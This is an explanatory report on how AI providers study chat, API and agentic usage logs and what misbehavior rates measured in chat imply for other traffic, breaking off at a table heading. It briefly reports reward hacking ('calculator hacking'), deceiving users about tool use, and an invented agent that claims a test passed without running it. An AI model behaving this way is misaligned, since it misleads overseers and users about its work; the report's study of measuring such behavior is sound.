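# Consumer chat, API and agentic traffic in published AI usage studies, and what misbehavior rates measured in chat say about other uses

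## What usage studies count and how traffic types differ

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, log the requests they receive. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make those two assistants, have published studies of these logs. The studies cover what people ask for, how much of it is work, which occupations normally do that kind of work, and how much of a task people hand over to the model. Surveys cover some of the same topics, but people misremember their own habits, and surveys don't include the conversations themselves.

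The best-known AI usage studies describe conversations that people typed into a chat window. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) wrote that most use had taken this form a year earlier. By the time of the report, sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that the model carried out with tools, and chat transcripts no longer captured everything people did. This matters for safety research as well as economics, because researchers have begun to measure how often models misbehave in real use, and a rate measured in chat directly describes only chat.

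### The ways people and software reach a model

In consumer chat, a person on a free or paid individual plan types a message into an assistant's app or website, reads the answer and may reply.

Application programming interface (API) traffic consists of requests that software sends to a model without using the provider's chat window. For example, a retailer's help page may pass a customer's question to a model, or a script may use one to sort invoices overnight with nobody watching. Anthropic's index counts API requests only if they go directly to Anthropic, through what is called the first-party API. It excludes requests that reach Claude through a cloud reseller or through a router that forwards requests to many companies' models. In a January summary of the index, Anthropic (2026) described Claude.ai as capturing consumer uses and the first-party API as capturing mostly business uses.

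In agentic use, the model carries out a task over several steps with tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might search the project, open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error, change another line and report back. Each request to run, search, read or change something is a tool call, and the full record of steps is a trajectory. A turn is one user message and the model's whole response to it, so a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex appear most often in the published data. Both began in early 2025 as command-line tools, which users operate by typing commands into a terminal. Web and desktop versions followed. Axios' *Office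 workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that Claude Code and a sister product, Cowork, were the first agentic tools to attract large numbers of people who don't write code.

Enterprise use is use under an organization's account or contract. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex from inside OpenAI, classifies people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans as individual users and people on the Business and Enterprise plans as organizational users.

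These names overlap because they sort traffic by different things. "API" describes the route a request takes, "agentic" the kind of work the model does, and "enterprise" the holder of the account. A bank's staff might chat on an enterprise plan while its website calls the API and its programmers run a coding agent. The agent may itself run over the API. The Decoder, in its coverage of Anthropic's February 2026 data, reported that Claude Code made up a growing share of API traffic. Chatting and delegating are also hard to separate. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called at least one external tool in the week before June 11, 2026, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns, so about four in ten turns in the "agentic" product used no external tool. They point out that tool use is a rough proxy for agency, since a simple question can trigger a web search. Anthropic's June index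 pools ordinary chat with Cowork under the label "Claude conversations", so one company's figure for "conversations" may include work that another company would file under agents.

### How a provider studies messages that no researcher reads

Logs contain medical worries, legal disputes and company secrets, so researchers at the providers mostly use software to read them. The procedure in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of the general method.

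They drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. An internal language model tool removed personal details. A second model read each message along with written definitions of the categories and chose a label. For one label, for example, the model had to judge whether the user's last message seemed likely to be part of someone's job, and its prompt gave "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a yes and "does ice reduce pimples?" as a no. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, because some messages are unclear without them. In the paper's invented example, a user types "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. The researchers saw only the labels, and published shares and totals. To check the labels, they ran the same prompts on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share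 them, and compared the results with human judgments.

Anthropic's main tool, Clio, groups similar conversations into clusters and has a model describe each cluster, while OpenAI's classifiers sort conversations into preset categories. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study by outside researchers, tests how well Clio protects privacy. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that some personal details might survive several stages of the pipeline.

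To protect privacy, providers drop groups so small that someone could identify a person or firm. According to a footnote in Anthropic's study of agents, its results therefore leave out tasks that only a small number of customers perform. This omission matters little when describing typical use, but it matters a good deal when looking for rare and dangerous uses.

The labels are also a model's judgments, made using categories that the company wrote. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with almost the same title as OpenAI's, applied OpenAI's categories to conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It reused them because the only descriptions of ChatGPT use across the whole user base rely on those categories. But it notes that "Practical Guidance", one of the largest categories, doesn't separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice.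 It also notes that when the platform's own models classify the conversations, the same vendor supplies both the product and the tool for measuring its use.

Classifier errors can also lean in one direction, which a larger sample does not fix. Anthropic's staff checked by hand how well Claude detected human involvement in agents' work. Claude was nearly always right when it labeled an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. The published share of actions with human involvement is therefore an upper bound.

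### Sampling frame and traffic mix

A study's sampling frame is the traffic it could have sampled from, after all exclusions. Chatterji and colleagues sampled only from consumer plans, which leaves out the API and ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Education plans. They also excluded people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, people who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or deactivated. A random sample from that frame represents the traffic in it, but however large the sample is, it provides no information about excluded traffic such as a law firm's enterprise account.

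A provider's traffic mix is the share of its total use that goes to each product, task type or kind of user. When use moves to a product that a study doesn't cover, the study can record a decline in something that is growing. Chatterji and colleagues found that "Technical Help", the category that includes programming, fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. They suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents, neither of which was in their data. Anthropic (2026), whose March index covered both chat and API traffic, found that coding tasks had moved from Claude.ai to more automated work over the API. Anthropic is a different company with different customers, so its finding makes the explanation plausible for ChatGPT but doesn't confirm it.

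Even within the consumer plans, the falling share is a little misleading. Requests for technical help fell from 12% to 5% of ChatGPT messages, but total messages grew more than fivefold over the same twelve months, so the number of these requests roughly doubled.

A study's sampling frame also limits the dates it covers. Earlier editions of Anthropic's index each used a seven-day sample, and the June edition switched to continuous sampling. With daily figures, Anthropic could see that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. A seven-day sample from mid-April would have overstated how common tax questions usually are.

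### Unit of count

A study's unit of count is what it counts as one item, which may be a user, message, turn, conversation, API request, tool call or token. A token is the chunk of text a model reads or writes in one step, roughly three-quarters of an English word.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Ninety-nine people each ask a chatbot one short question and get a 200-token answer. A hundredth person gives an agent one instruction, and the agent makes 60 tool calls and writes 19,800 tokens, as many as the other 99 answers combined. After each tool call, the agent's software sends the result back to the model in a new request, so the task takes 61 requests.

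| Unit of count | 99 people with a question | One person with an agent | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Turns | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Requests to the model | 99 | 61 | 38% |
| Output tokens | 19,800 | 19,800 | 50% |
| Tool calls | 0 | 60 | 100% |

So agentic use can correctly be reported as 1% of this traffic, half of it or all of it, depending on the measure. Counting users shows how widely a habit has spread, while counting tokens comes closer to measuring how much the model produces. Averages can also mislead. Averaging the agent's share of each person's tokens over the hundred people gives 1% again, though the agent wrote half the text. Johnston and colleagues report a similar gap in real data. Among OpenAI's active individual users, fewer than 1% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the group's output tokens.

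The same work can produce different message counts in different products. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Johnston and colleagues conclude that active users, chats and message volume may become less informative as agents spread, and propose measures such as running time and the difficulty of the delegated task.

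Researchers can't always choose which unit to count. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it runs the product, so one of its studies could report on about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. On the public API, Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same piece of work, so its study of agents sampled 998,481 individual tool calls there. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, a job that takes hundreds of file edits appears in the sample far more often than one that takes two steps.

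### Misbehavior rates

A misbehavior rate is a fraction. For a category of undesired behavior $c$,

$$r_c = \frac{k_c}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of items a study examined and $k_c$ the number in which a grader found the behavior. A grader is a language model with a fixed prompt that labels transcripts.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of measure on ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI. Its 20 categories include disallowed content, such as certain sexual material, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The grader labeled only the model's last response in each conversation it was given. One category was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behavior that earns a model credit in training without doing what its developers wanted). Its rate in production was 35.2 per 100,000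 for GPT-5.4.

The choice of frame and unit also affects the denominator of a misbehavior rate. Suppose the agent in the invented example tells its user that a test passed when it never ran the test. That is one misbehavior in 100 turns (1%), or one in 160 requests (about 0.6%). The rate is one in one among agentic turns and zero in 99 among chat turns, so "1% of turns" would describe neither group.

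The number of misbehaviors counted depends on the grader. Williams and colleagues say that their rates are the outputs of a fixed procedure, which they validated but which may be imperfect. When a behavior is rare, a few grading errors can greatly distort its rate. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 turns, and the grader catches those 10 but wrongly flags 10 more, the measured rate is double the real one. A grader that works well on short chats may also do worse on a trajectory of several hundred steps. On the API, Anthropic often can't tell whether an alarming action was real or part of a security test.

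Williams and colleagues excluded enterprise, API and Codex traffic from their main experiments, and they describe their production estimates as most representative of the traffic that remained after filtering. The model may well behave differently on other traffic. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that it had paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its existing evaluations had missed.

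How far a misbehavior rate measured in chat applies to API, agentic and enterprise work depends on how much of that work consists of tasks that also appear in chat. If the model behaves the same way on each of those tasks in both settings, researchers can reweight the chat rate to match the mix of tasks in the other traffic. Chat logs provide no rate for tasks that agents do but chat users never request.

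## Clio and the first Anthropic Economic Index reports

To compare chat with other traffic task by task, researchers need a way to label what millions of conversations are about. Anthropic described its tool for this in *Clio* (December 2024) and used it to sort conversations by occupation in the Economic Index reports of February and March 2025. All three publications took their usage figures from consumer chat alone. Later editions of the index give newer figures but still divide use into automation and augmentation.

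### How Clio works

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and extracts attributes called "facets" from each one, such as its topic, language or number of turns. A simple program can count turns. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, identifies the topic by answering a fixed question ("What is the user's overall request for the assistant?") in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. In an example from WildChat, a user wanted a caption for a video on why local small businesses should use video marketing. The model summarized this as a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses, which is close but changes "video" to "digital".

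Another model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means uses the embeddings to group the summaries. It places *k* centers among the embeddings, assigns each summary to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The number of groups, *k*, can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

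To name a cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Both should fit the summaries from the cluster but not the ones outside it.

Thousands of clusters are still too many to look through, so Clio groups them too. It sorts the clusters into neighborhoods of about 40 and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighborhood. Claude then merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to match its contents. Clio repeats the process until the top level is short enough to browse. The caption request was in a cluster about writing social media captions, which was part of a category about social media content, within a broader one about digital marketing.

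Clio protects privacy at each of these steps. The models that write the summaries and cluster names are instructed to omit private details. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations (*CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 chats as an example). A model then audits the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organization. Clio's developers estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so Anthropic could afford to run it often.

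### How Anthropic validated Clio

Anthropic's staff checked Clio's summaries and clusters by hand. They compared 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half drawn from those flagged by safety systems, with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary omitted some of the user's requests. They also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

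In an end-to-end test of Clio, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing, its accuracy was 84%.

These are good results on a fairly easy test. Claude wrote each artificial chat to fit a single topic, whereas real users change topics. The researchers also gave Clio the 20 topics in advance, so the 94% measures only how well Clio sorts conversations under given headings. When Clio wrote its own headings, most were sensible, but it put a large share of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

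A language model used as a privacy auditor classified about 10% of a sample of 5,000 raw conversations as containing private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the finished cluster descriptions. The auditor classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

### What Clio found in consumer chat

The usage findings in *Clio* are based on one million conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans between October 17 and 24, 2024. Each conversation counted once, regardless of length. The largest category, web and mobile app development, made up just over 10% of the sample, and writing, research and education accounted for 6–10% each.

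The researchers also ran Clio on two public collections of chats, and the mixes were quite different. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to probe the models' limits. So even among chat services, one provider's traffic mix is a poor guide to another's.

### From conversations to O\*NET tasks

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first Economic Index report, replaced Clio's own categories with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupational tasks. This official list lets researchers compare Claude's traffic with employment statistics, but it has 19,530 entries, too many for the model to read at once.

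To solve this, the researchers used Clio's grouping method to arrange the tasks in a tree, with 12 top-level headings and 474 middle-level ones. A model first classified whether each conversation "possibly" involved an occupational task. If so, Claude chose the best top-level heading, then the best middle-level heading under it, and then a single O\*NET task. The researchers dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

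Many O\*NET tasks belong to several occupations, and in that case the researchers divided the conversations evenly. The count for an occupation $o$ is

$$N_o = \sum_{t \in T_o} \frac{n_t}{m_t},$$

where $T_o$ is the set of tasks listed for the occupation, $n_t$ the number of conversations matched to task $t$, and $m_t$ the number of occupations that share the task. If 1,000 conversations match a debugging task that four occupations share, each occupation gets 250.

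The labels describe the kind of task rather than the person asking. A question about diet counts toward dietitians' work even if the user just wants to lose weight. About 23% of the conversations left after screening were not for work, but most of these still matched an occupational task.

The usage figures are fairly reliable for broad groups such as "computer and mathematical occupations", but not for individual tasks. Human checkers reviewed 150 conversations and accepted 95.3% of the top-level labels, 91.3% of the middle-level ones and 86% of the individual tasks. The researchers also repeated the analysis by matching whole Clio clusters, instead of single conversations, to O\*NET tasks. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but it fell as low as 0.47 for individual tasks, partly because O\*NET contains near-duplicates, such as two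 separate entries about troubleshooting faulty systems. Anyone who wants to reweight a misbehavior rate by task would therefore do better to use broad groups.

### The five interaction patterns

The index also measures how people work with the model. A classifier labels each conversation with whichever of five patterns appears most often in it. Handa and colleagues count two of the patterns as automation, in which the model carries out a task with little human involvement, and three as augmentation, in which the person and the model work together. The shares below come from Anthropic (2025), the February announcement of the index.

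| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a whole task with minimal interaction, such as formatting a document | 27.8% |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Mainly reports back what happened, such as the next error message from a script | 14.8% |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines the model's output over several rounds, such as a draft marketing strategy | 31.3% |
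| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation, such as how neural networks work | 23.3% |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks the model to check the user's own work, such as a database query | 2.8% |

The five shares come to 42.6% automation and 57.4% augmentation, in a sample of one million Free and Pro conversations from one week in December 2024. The classifier could also label a conversation "None", and was prompted to do so liberally. The five shares add up to 100%, so they exclude those conversations.

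Human checkers agreed with the classifier's choice of pattern in 90.7% of 150 conversations. Many mistakes, such as confusing learning with validation, wouldn't change the split between automation and augmentation, because both patterns count as augmentation. But if every mistake had wrongly moved a conversation from automation to augmentation, the true augmentation share would be about 48%, so augmentation's lead over automation is less certain than the precision of the reported figures suggests.

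The index defines "automation" broadly. It includes a user typing "format this in Markdown" and waiting for the answer, even though a person started the task and received the result. Feedback loops also count as automation but involve even more human effort. Nearly all of them were coding conversations in which the user ran the program, copied the error message and pasted it back, steps that a coding agent takes itself.

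### First results for coding and automation

Computer and mathematical occupations, which include software development, accounted for 37.2% of the conversations in the February report, although only 3.4% of US workers have such jobs. Arts and media came second with 10.3%. The computing figure isn't comparable with Clio's 10% for app development two months earlier, because the occupational category is much broader and the February analysis excluded conversations with no connection to any job.

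AI use reached many occupations but covered a large share of tasks in only a few. About 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in at least three-quarters. The researchers also counted accounts instead of conversations, in case programmers were opening more chats than everyone else, and the distribution across occupations barely changed.

The March report covered another million Free and Pro conversations, from the 11 days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The computing share rose by about three percentage points. Augmentation stayed at 57%, while learning rose from about 23% to about 28% of conversations. Automation didn't dominate in any occupational category, though computing was close to an even split between automation and augmentation.

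The three-point rise in computing is hard to interpret. The new model was better at programming, which may well have attracted programmers. But between the two reports, Anthropic also stopped screening conversations for occupational relevance, began removing those its safety classifiers had flagged, and used the newer model for much of the labeling. It reports that the new filter gave similar results to the old one, but a rise this small could still reflect the changes in method.

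The automation share changed after appearing stable. By September 2025, Anthropic found that the directive share had risen from 27% to 39%. In January 2026, it reported that augmentation had risen again to just over half of Claude.ai conversations.

### Missing traffic and unseen output

*Clio* excludes Team, Enterprise and API customers because the research concerned individual use. Handa and colleagues excluded the same customers, and thought it "quite likely" that their sample differed in important ways from API data. Anthropic also said in its announcement that it did not consider the data representative of AI use in general, partly because it markets Claude as a coding model.

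Leaving out this traffic made Claude's overall use look less automated than it was. When Anthropic first added API data in September 2025, it found automation patterns in 77% of business API use, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Leaving out coding agents probably had a similar effect. In another early analysis, Anthropic applied the two labels to 500,000 coding interactions from Claude.ai and Claude Code, and MediaPost's *Anthropic*, a commentary on the results, reports more automation in Claude Code than on Claude.ai.

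The studies can also mislabel the chats they did include, because the classifier sees only the conversation and not what the user does next. In the announcement's example, a user asks Claude for a complete memo and then edits it by hand. The conversation looks like automation, but the user did part of the work. Handa and colleagues conclude from such cases that the true share of augmentation may be higher than 57%.

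The error can also go the other way. Suppose an accountant spends twenty messages improving a script that sorts invoices, then sets it to run every night. The classifier would label the conversation task iteration, which counts as augmentation, even though it produced an automated process. The same would happen if a developer perfected a prompt in the chat window and then pasted it into a program that calls the API.

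Which error is larger depends on two quantities that the reports don't measure. Let $q$ be the share of "automation" conversations whose output the user goes on to rework, and $p$ the share of "augmentation" conversations whose output goes on to do a job unattended. The corrected share of automation is then

$$A = 0.426\,(1-q) + 0.574\,p,$$

so the chat labels understate automation only if $p$ is more than about 0.74 times $q$. If users rework a quarter of what they hand over, for example, then roughly 19% of the collaborative conversations would have to end in something that runs by itself. That seems like a lot, given that two-fifths of them are requests for explanations. Counted by conversations, the correction that Handa and colleagues suggest looks the more likely one.

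The answer could easily be different if usage were measured by work done rather than by number of conversations. The conversation that produced the accountant's script counts once, even though the script runs 365 times a year.

Chat logs can't establish how people use Claude's outputs after a conversation, so Anthropic has since started to ask people directly. In a test of an automated interviewing tool, Anthropic had Claude interview 1,250 professionals. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index added a survey of users.

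## OpenAI's study of ChatGPT messages and its later updates

The first Economic Index reports covered customers of Anthropic, which markets its model for coding. ChatGPT has a larger and broader user base. By July 2025, about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were sending it 18 billion messages a week. *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025 by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, was the first economics paper to use OpenAI's internal data on these messages. OpenAI has since applied the paper's classifiers to newer messages for a dataset called Signals. Version 3.0, released on October 26, 2026, covers messages through September 2026.

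### What the researchers sampled

The main sample, described earlier, contains one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. The messages date from May 15, 2024 to June 26, 2025.

The researchers had two other sources. OpenAI's counts of all messages on the three plans gave exact daily totals, so only the split between work and other purposes is an estimate. An outside vendor supplied job and education data from public sources for about 130,000 users. The researchers could run only approved queries on these data, and only for groups of at least 100 people. About 40,000 of these users had usable occupation data, and the results for them may not hold for all users.

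### The labels

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each message four labels: whether it was for work, its topic, what kind of response the user wanted, and which O\*NET work activity it matched. The larger GPT-5 added a fifth label for whether the user seemed satisfied, based on their next message.

The model chose the topic from 24 narrow categories, which the researchers combined into seven groups. Two of the groups are easy to confuse. "Seeking Information" covers facts that are the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, while "Practical Guidance" covers advice fitted to the user, such as a training plan for that race.

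The label for the kind of response has three values:

- **Asking** means seeking information or advice, as in "What's the difference between correlation and causation?"
- **Doing** means requesting a piece of output or a completed task, as in "Rewrite this email to make it more formal."
- **Expressing** means doing neither, for example when the user shares a feeling.

A "doing" message may not be agentic, since rewriting an email takes one response and no tools. "Doing" also differs from Anthropic's "automation", because OpenAI labels individual messages while Anthropic labels whole conversations. Someone who asks for a cover letter and then requests nine changes has sent ten "doing" messages, but Anthropic's classifier would probably label the conversation "task iteration", which counts as augmentation.

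### How well the labels match human judgment

In their check on WildChat, the researchers measured how well the model and staff annotators agreed, using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of messages on which two labelers agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two people each label half of the messages as work, they will agree on half by luck, so agreeing on 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

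| Label | Messages tested | Two humans | Model and most common human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 149 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 149 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic (seven groups) | 149 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| O\*NET work activity | 100 | 0.37 | Not measured |
| User satisfaction | 149 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The model scores higher than a human annotator in the last column, but the comparison slightly favors the model. The most common label among three people is less erratic than one person's label, so it is easier to agree with. When the researchers counted the model as one more annotator, agreement rose only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68 for work and from 0.46 to 0.48 for topic. So the model labels about as consistently as a person does, though people often disagree about topics.

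In classifying topics, the model also chose Seeking Information, Technical Help and Self-Expression less often than the annotators did, and Practical Guidance and Multimedia more often. The true share of technical requests may therefore be somewhat higher than published, although 149 messages are too few to say by how much. For the kind of response, the model chose "doing" too often, so its errors probably don't explain why "asking" was the most common category.

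The satisfaction label is the weakest, with a kappa of only 0.14. The researchers report that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one by July 2025, but the low kappa gives little reason to trust that ratio. They kept the label partly because it is somewhat related to users' own ratings. After a thumbs-up, the next message was 9.5 times as likely to be labeled "good" as "bad".

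### Results to mid-2025

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages grew from 213 million to 716 million a day, while other messages grew from 238 million to 1.9 billion. New users don't explain most of the shift, because people who had joined by mid-2024 moved toward non-work use to a similar extent.

Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing together accounted for nearly 80% of messages. Practical Guidance stayed at about 29%. Writing fell from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, and Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24%. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework existing text. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of all messages.

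Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages over the whole period, mathematical calculation for 3%, and data analysis for 0.4%. These three categories make up Technical Help.

Over the whole period, 49% of messages were "asking", 40% "doing" and 11% "expressing". "Asking" and "doing" were level in July 2024, but by late June 2025 "asking" was at 51.6%, "doing" at 34.6% and "expressing" at 13.8%. Among work messages, however, about 56% were "doing", and most of those were writing tasks.

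### Signals to September 2026

Signals 3.0 labels a million messages a month from July 2024 onward, using the same prompts as the 2025 paper. It covers adults on the Free, Plus and Pro plans and on Go, a cheaper subscription. Rijo (2026) reviewed all 24 downloadable files for *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The table combines his figures with the Seeking Information figures from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. The row for other topics is the remainder after subtracting the five named groups.

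| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking Information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical Help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Self-Expression and other topics | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The three largest groups now make up about 70% of messages, so the widely quoted "nearly 80%" figure is out of date. Much of the drop was offset by growth in the shares of requests to create or analyze images and other media, and of conversation and miscellaneous requests.

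It would be a mistake to join these figures to those in the 2025 paper. The paper put Seeking Information at 24% in mid-2025, but Search Engine Journal found only 18.3% for June 2025 in Signals and no explanation in the October release. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* gives a likely reason. The paper took one message from each sampled conversation, whereas Signals samples all messages with equal probability. If conversation $j$ contains $m_j$ user messages, of which $m_{jc}$ are on topic $c$, then across $J$ conversations the two methods estimate

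$$\text{paper: } \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\frac{m_{jc}}{m_j}, \qquad \text{Signals: } \frac{\sum_j m_{jc}}{\sum_j m_j}.$$

Suppose one person sends a single message asking when a film comes out, and another sends nine messages about a cover letter. The paper's method gives Seeking Information a share of 50%, and the Signals method gives it 10%. Both are correct, but the paper's method gives short conversations as much weight as long ones. If each conversation kept to one topic, information-seeking conversations would only need to be about 30% shorter than the rest to explain the whole gap between 24% and 18.3%. That seems plausible for people looking up facts.

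The same problem affects the figures for work. The change in method could account for most of the apparent recovery after June 2025, from 27% in the paper to 32.2% in Signals, because Signals also gives a higher figure for the start of the period. It reports 51.6% for July 2024, compared with the paper's 47% for June 2024.

Sampling error is tiny with a million messages a month, and so is the effect of the random noise that OpenAI adds to protect privacy. By the formula in OpenAI's documentation for the first version, the noise typically shifts a count by no more than a couple of dozen messages, which could distort the figure for a rare topic in a small US state but not a worldwide share. Mislabeling and revisions are bigger worries. So far, each new version of Signals has also changed the figures for earlier months.

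### "From asking to doing"

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), a post on the previous version of the data, describes ChatGPT as moving beyond answers and into action. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. But this compares work with non-work use and doesn't show that "doing" has become more common over time. In the 2025 paper, the share of "doing" had been falling, and "asking" is still the largest category outside work, where most messages come from. If people are handing over more tasks to OpenAI's models, much of that change may be in products these data exclude.

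OpenAI's October release, *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 O\*NET activities. Search Engine Journal reports that in the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common activities made up an average of 56.0% of classified work messages in the first quarter of 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Human annotators agreed only modestly on labels of this kind, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The decline is more believable, provided the classifier made similar mistakes throughout.

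### Why the programming share is so small

The paper and Signals are good evidence of how adults with individual accounts use ChatGPT, but they can't show how people and companies use OpenAI's models overall. OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026) that leaving out enterprise and Codex use "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases."

The programming share is small partly because most ChatGPT users aren't programmers. Among users in computer-related occupations, Technical Help made up 37% of work messages, compared with 16% for engineers and scientists and about 8% for other occupations. Chatterji and colleagues also suggest that a difference in users partly explains why programming is so much more common in Anthropic's early data. The denominators also differ, because the 4.2% is a share of all ChatGPT messages and the 33% they quote for Claude is a share of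 work-related conversations.

The sampling frame lowers the share further, because it leaves out programming done through the API, in Codex or on an employer's ChatGPT plan. The samples also exclude people who opt out of training, which anyone pasting in an employer's code has a good reason to do, so some people who program in ordinary ChatGPT on their own accounts will be missing too.

These omissions could matter a lot. If individual ChatGPT messages make up a fraction $a$ of all use, and technical work makes up 4.6% of those messages and a share $x$ of everything else, the overall technical share is

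$$T = 0.046\,a + x\,(1-a).$$

Signals reports neither $a$ nor $x$, but Codex's share of tokens gives a rough sense of scale. Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens of OpenAI's individual users in June 2026. If all of that was technical work, and so were 4.6% of the remaining tokens, technical work would account for about 20% of these users' tokens. This is only an illustration, since some people use Codex for other things and a request for code may well produce a longer answer than a request for a recipe. Still, a share of 4.6% in chat could be several times too low for individual users' overall use, even before counting enterprise or API customers.

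The falling share also can't be used to work out how many programmers have left ChatGPT for other tools. The number of technical requests was still growing up to mid-2025. For later months, the Signals topic files give shares of messages without totals, so a drop could mean that programmers left or that everyone else used ChatGPT more. OpenAI would have to follow the same users across ChatGPT, Codex and the API to find out how many programmers switched.

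## The Anthropic Economic Index after API traffic was added

OpenAI's Signals data cover only individual ChatGPT accounts. Anthropic's Economic Index included both chat and API traffic in its editions of September 2025 and January, March and June 2026. These editions allow a direct comparison of the two, at least among one company's customers. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's page for the index still listed its last update as June 26, so the June edition appears to be the latest.

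### What each edition sampled

The chat samples consist of whole conversations, but each API record in the September and January editions is one prompt and its response, because Anthropic can't link API requests to earlier ones. If a shopper sends eight messages to a retailer's support bot, the sample might contain only the bot's fifth reply and the prompt for it.

| Edition | Dates of the traffic | Chat sample | API sample |
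|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | August 2025 (chat: August 4–11) | 1 million Free and Pro conversations | 1 million records from customers who account for about half of first-party API use |
| January 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | 1 million Free, Pro and Max conversations | 1 million first-party API records |
| March 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | Claude.ai conversations | First-party API records, many from Claude Code |
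| June 2026 | Continuous sampling, including April and May 2026 | Chat and Cowork conversations together | First-party API, with Claude Code separate |

The reports differ in how they treat Claude Code. Anthropic's notes on the September and January samples don't mention it. In March, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. In June, Anthropic reported Claude Code separately from the first-party API, so June figures for the API may cover less than March figures. June figures for "conversations" include Cowork, so they may cover more than March figures.

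The set of API customers may have changed too. The September sample came from a pool of customers, while the January notes describe the sample only as first-party API traffic. If Anthropic widened the pool, some of the apparent change between August and November 2025 could be due to the added customers.

### The mix of tasks

"Coding" in the table below means tasks that belong to computer and mathematical occupations.

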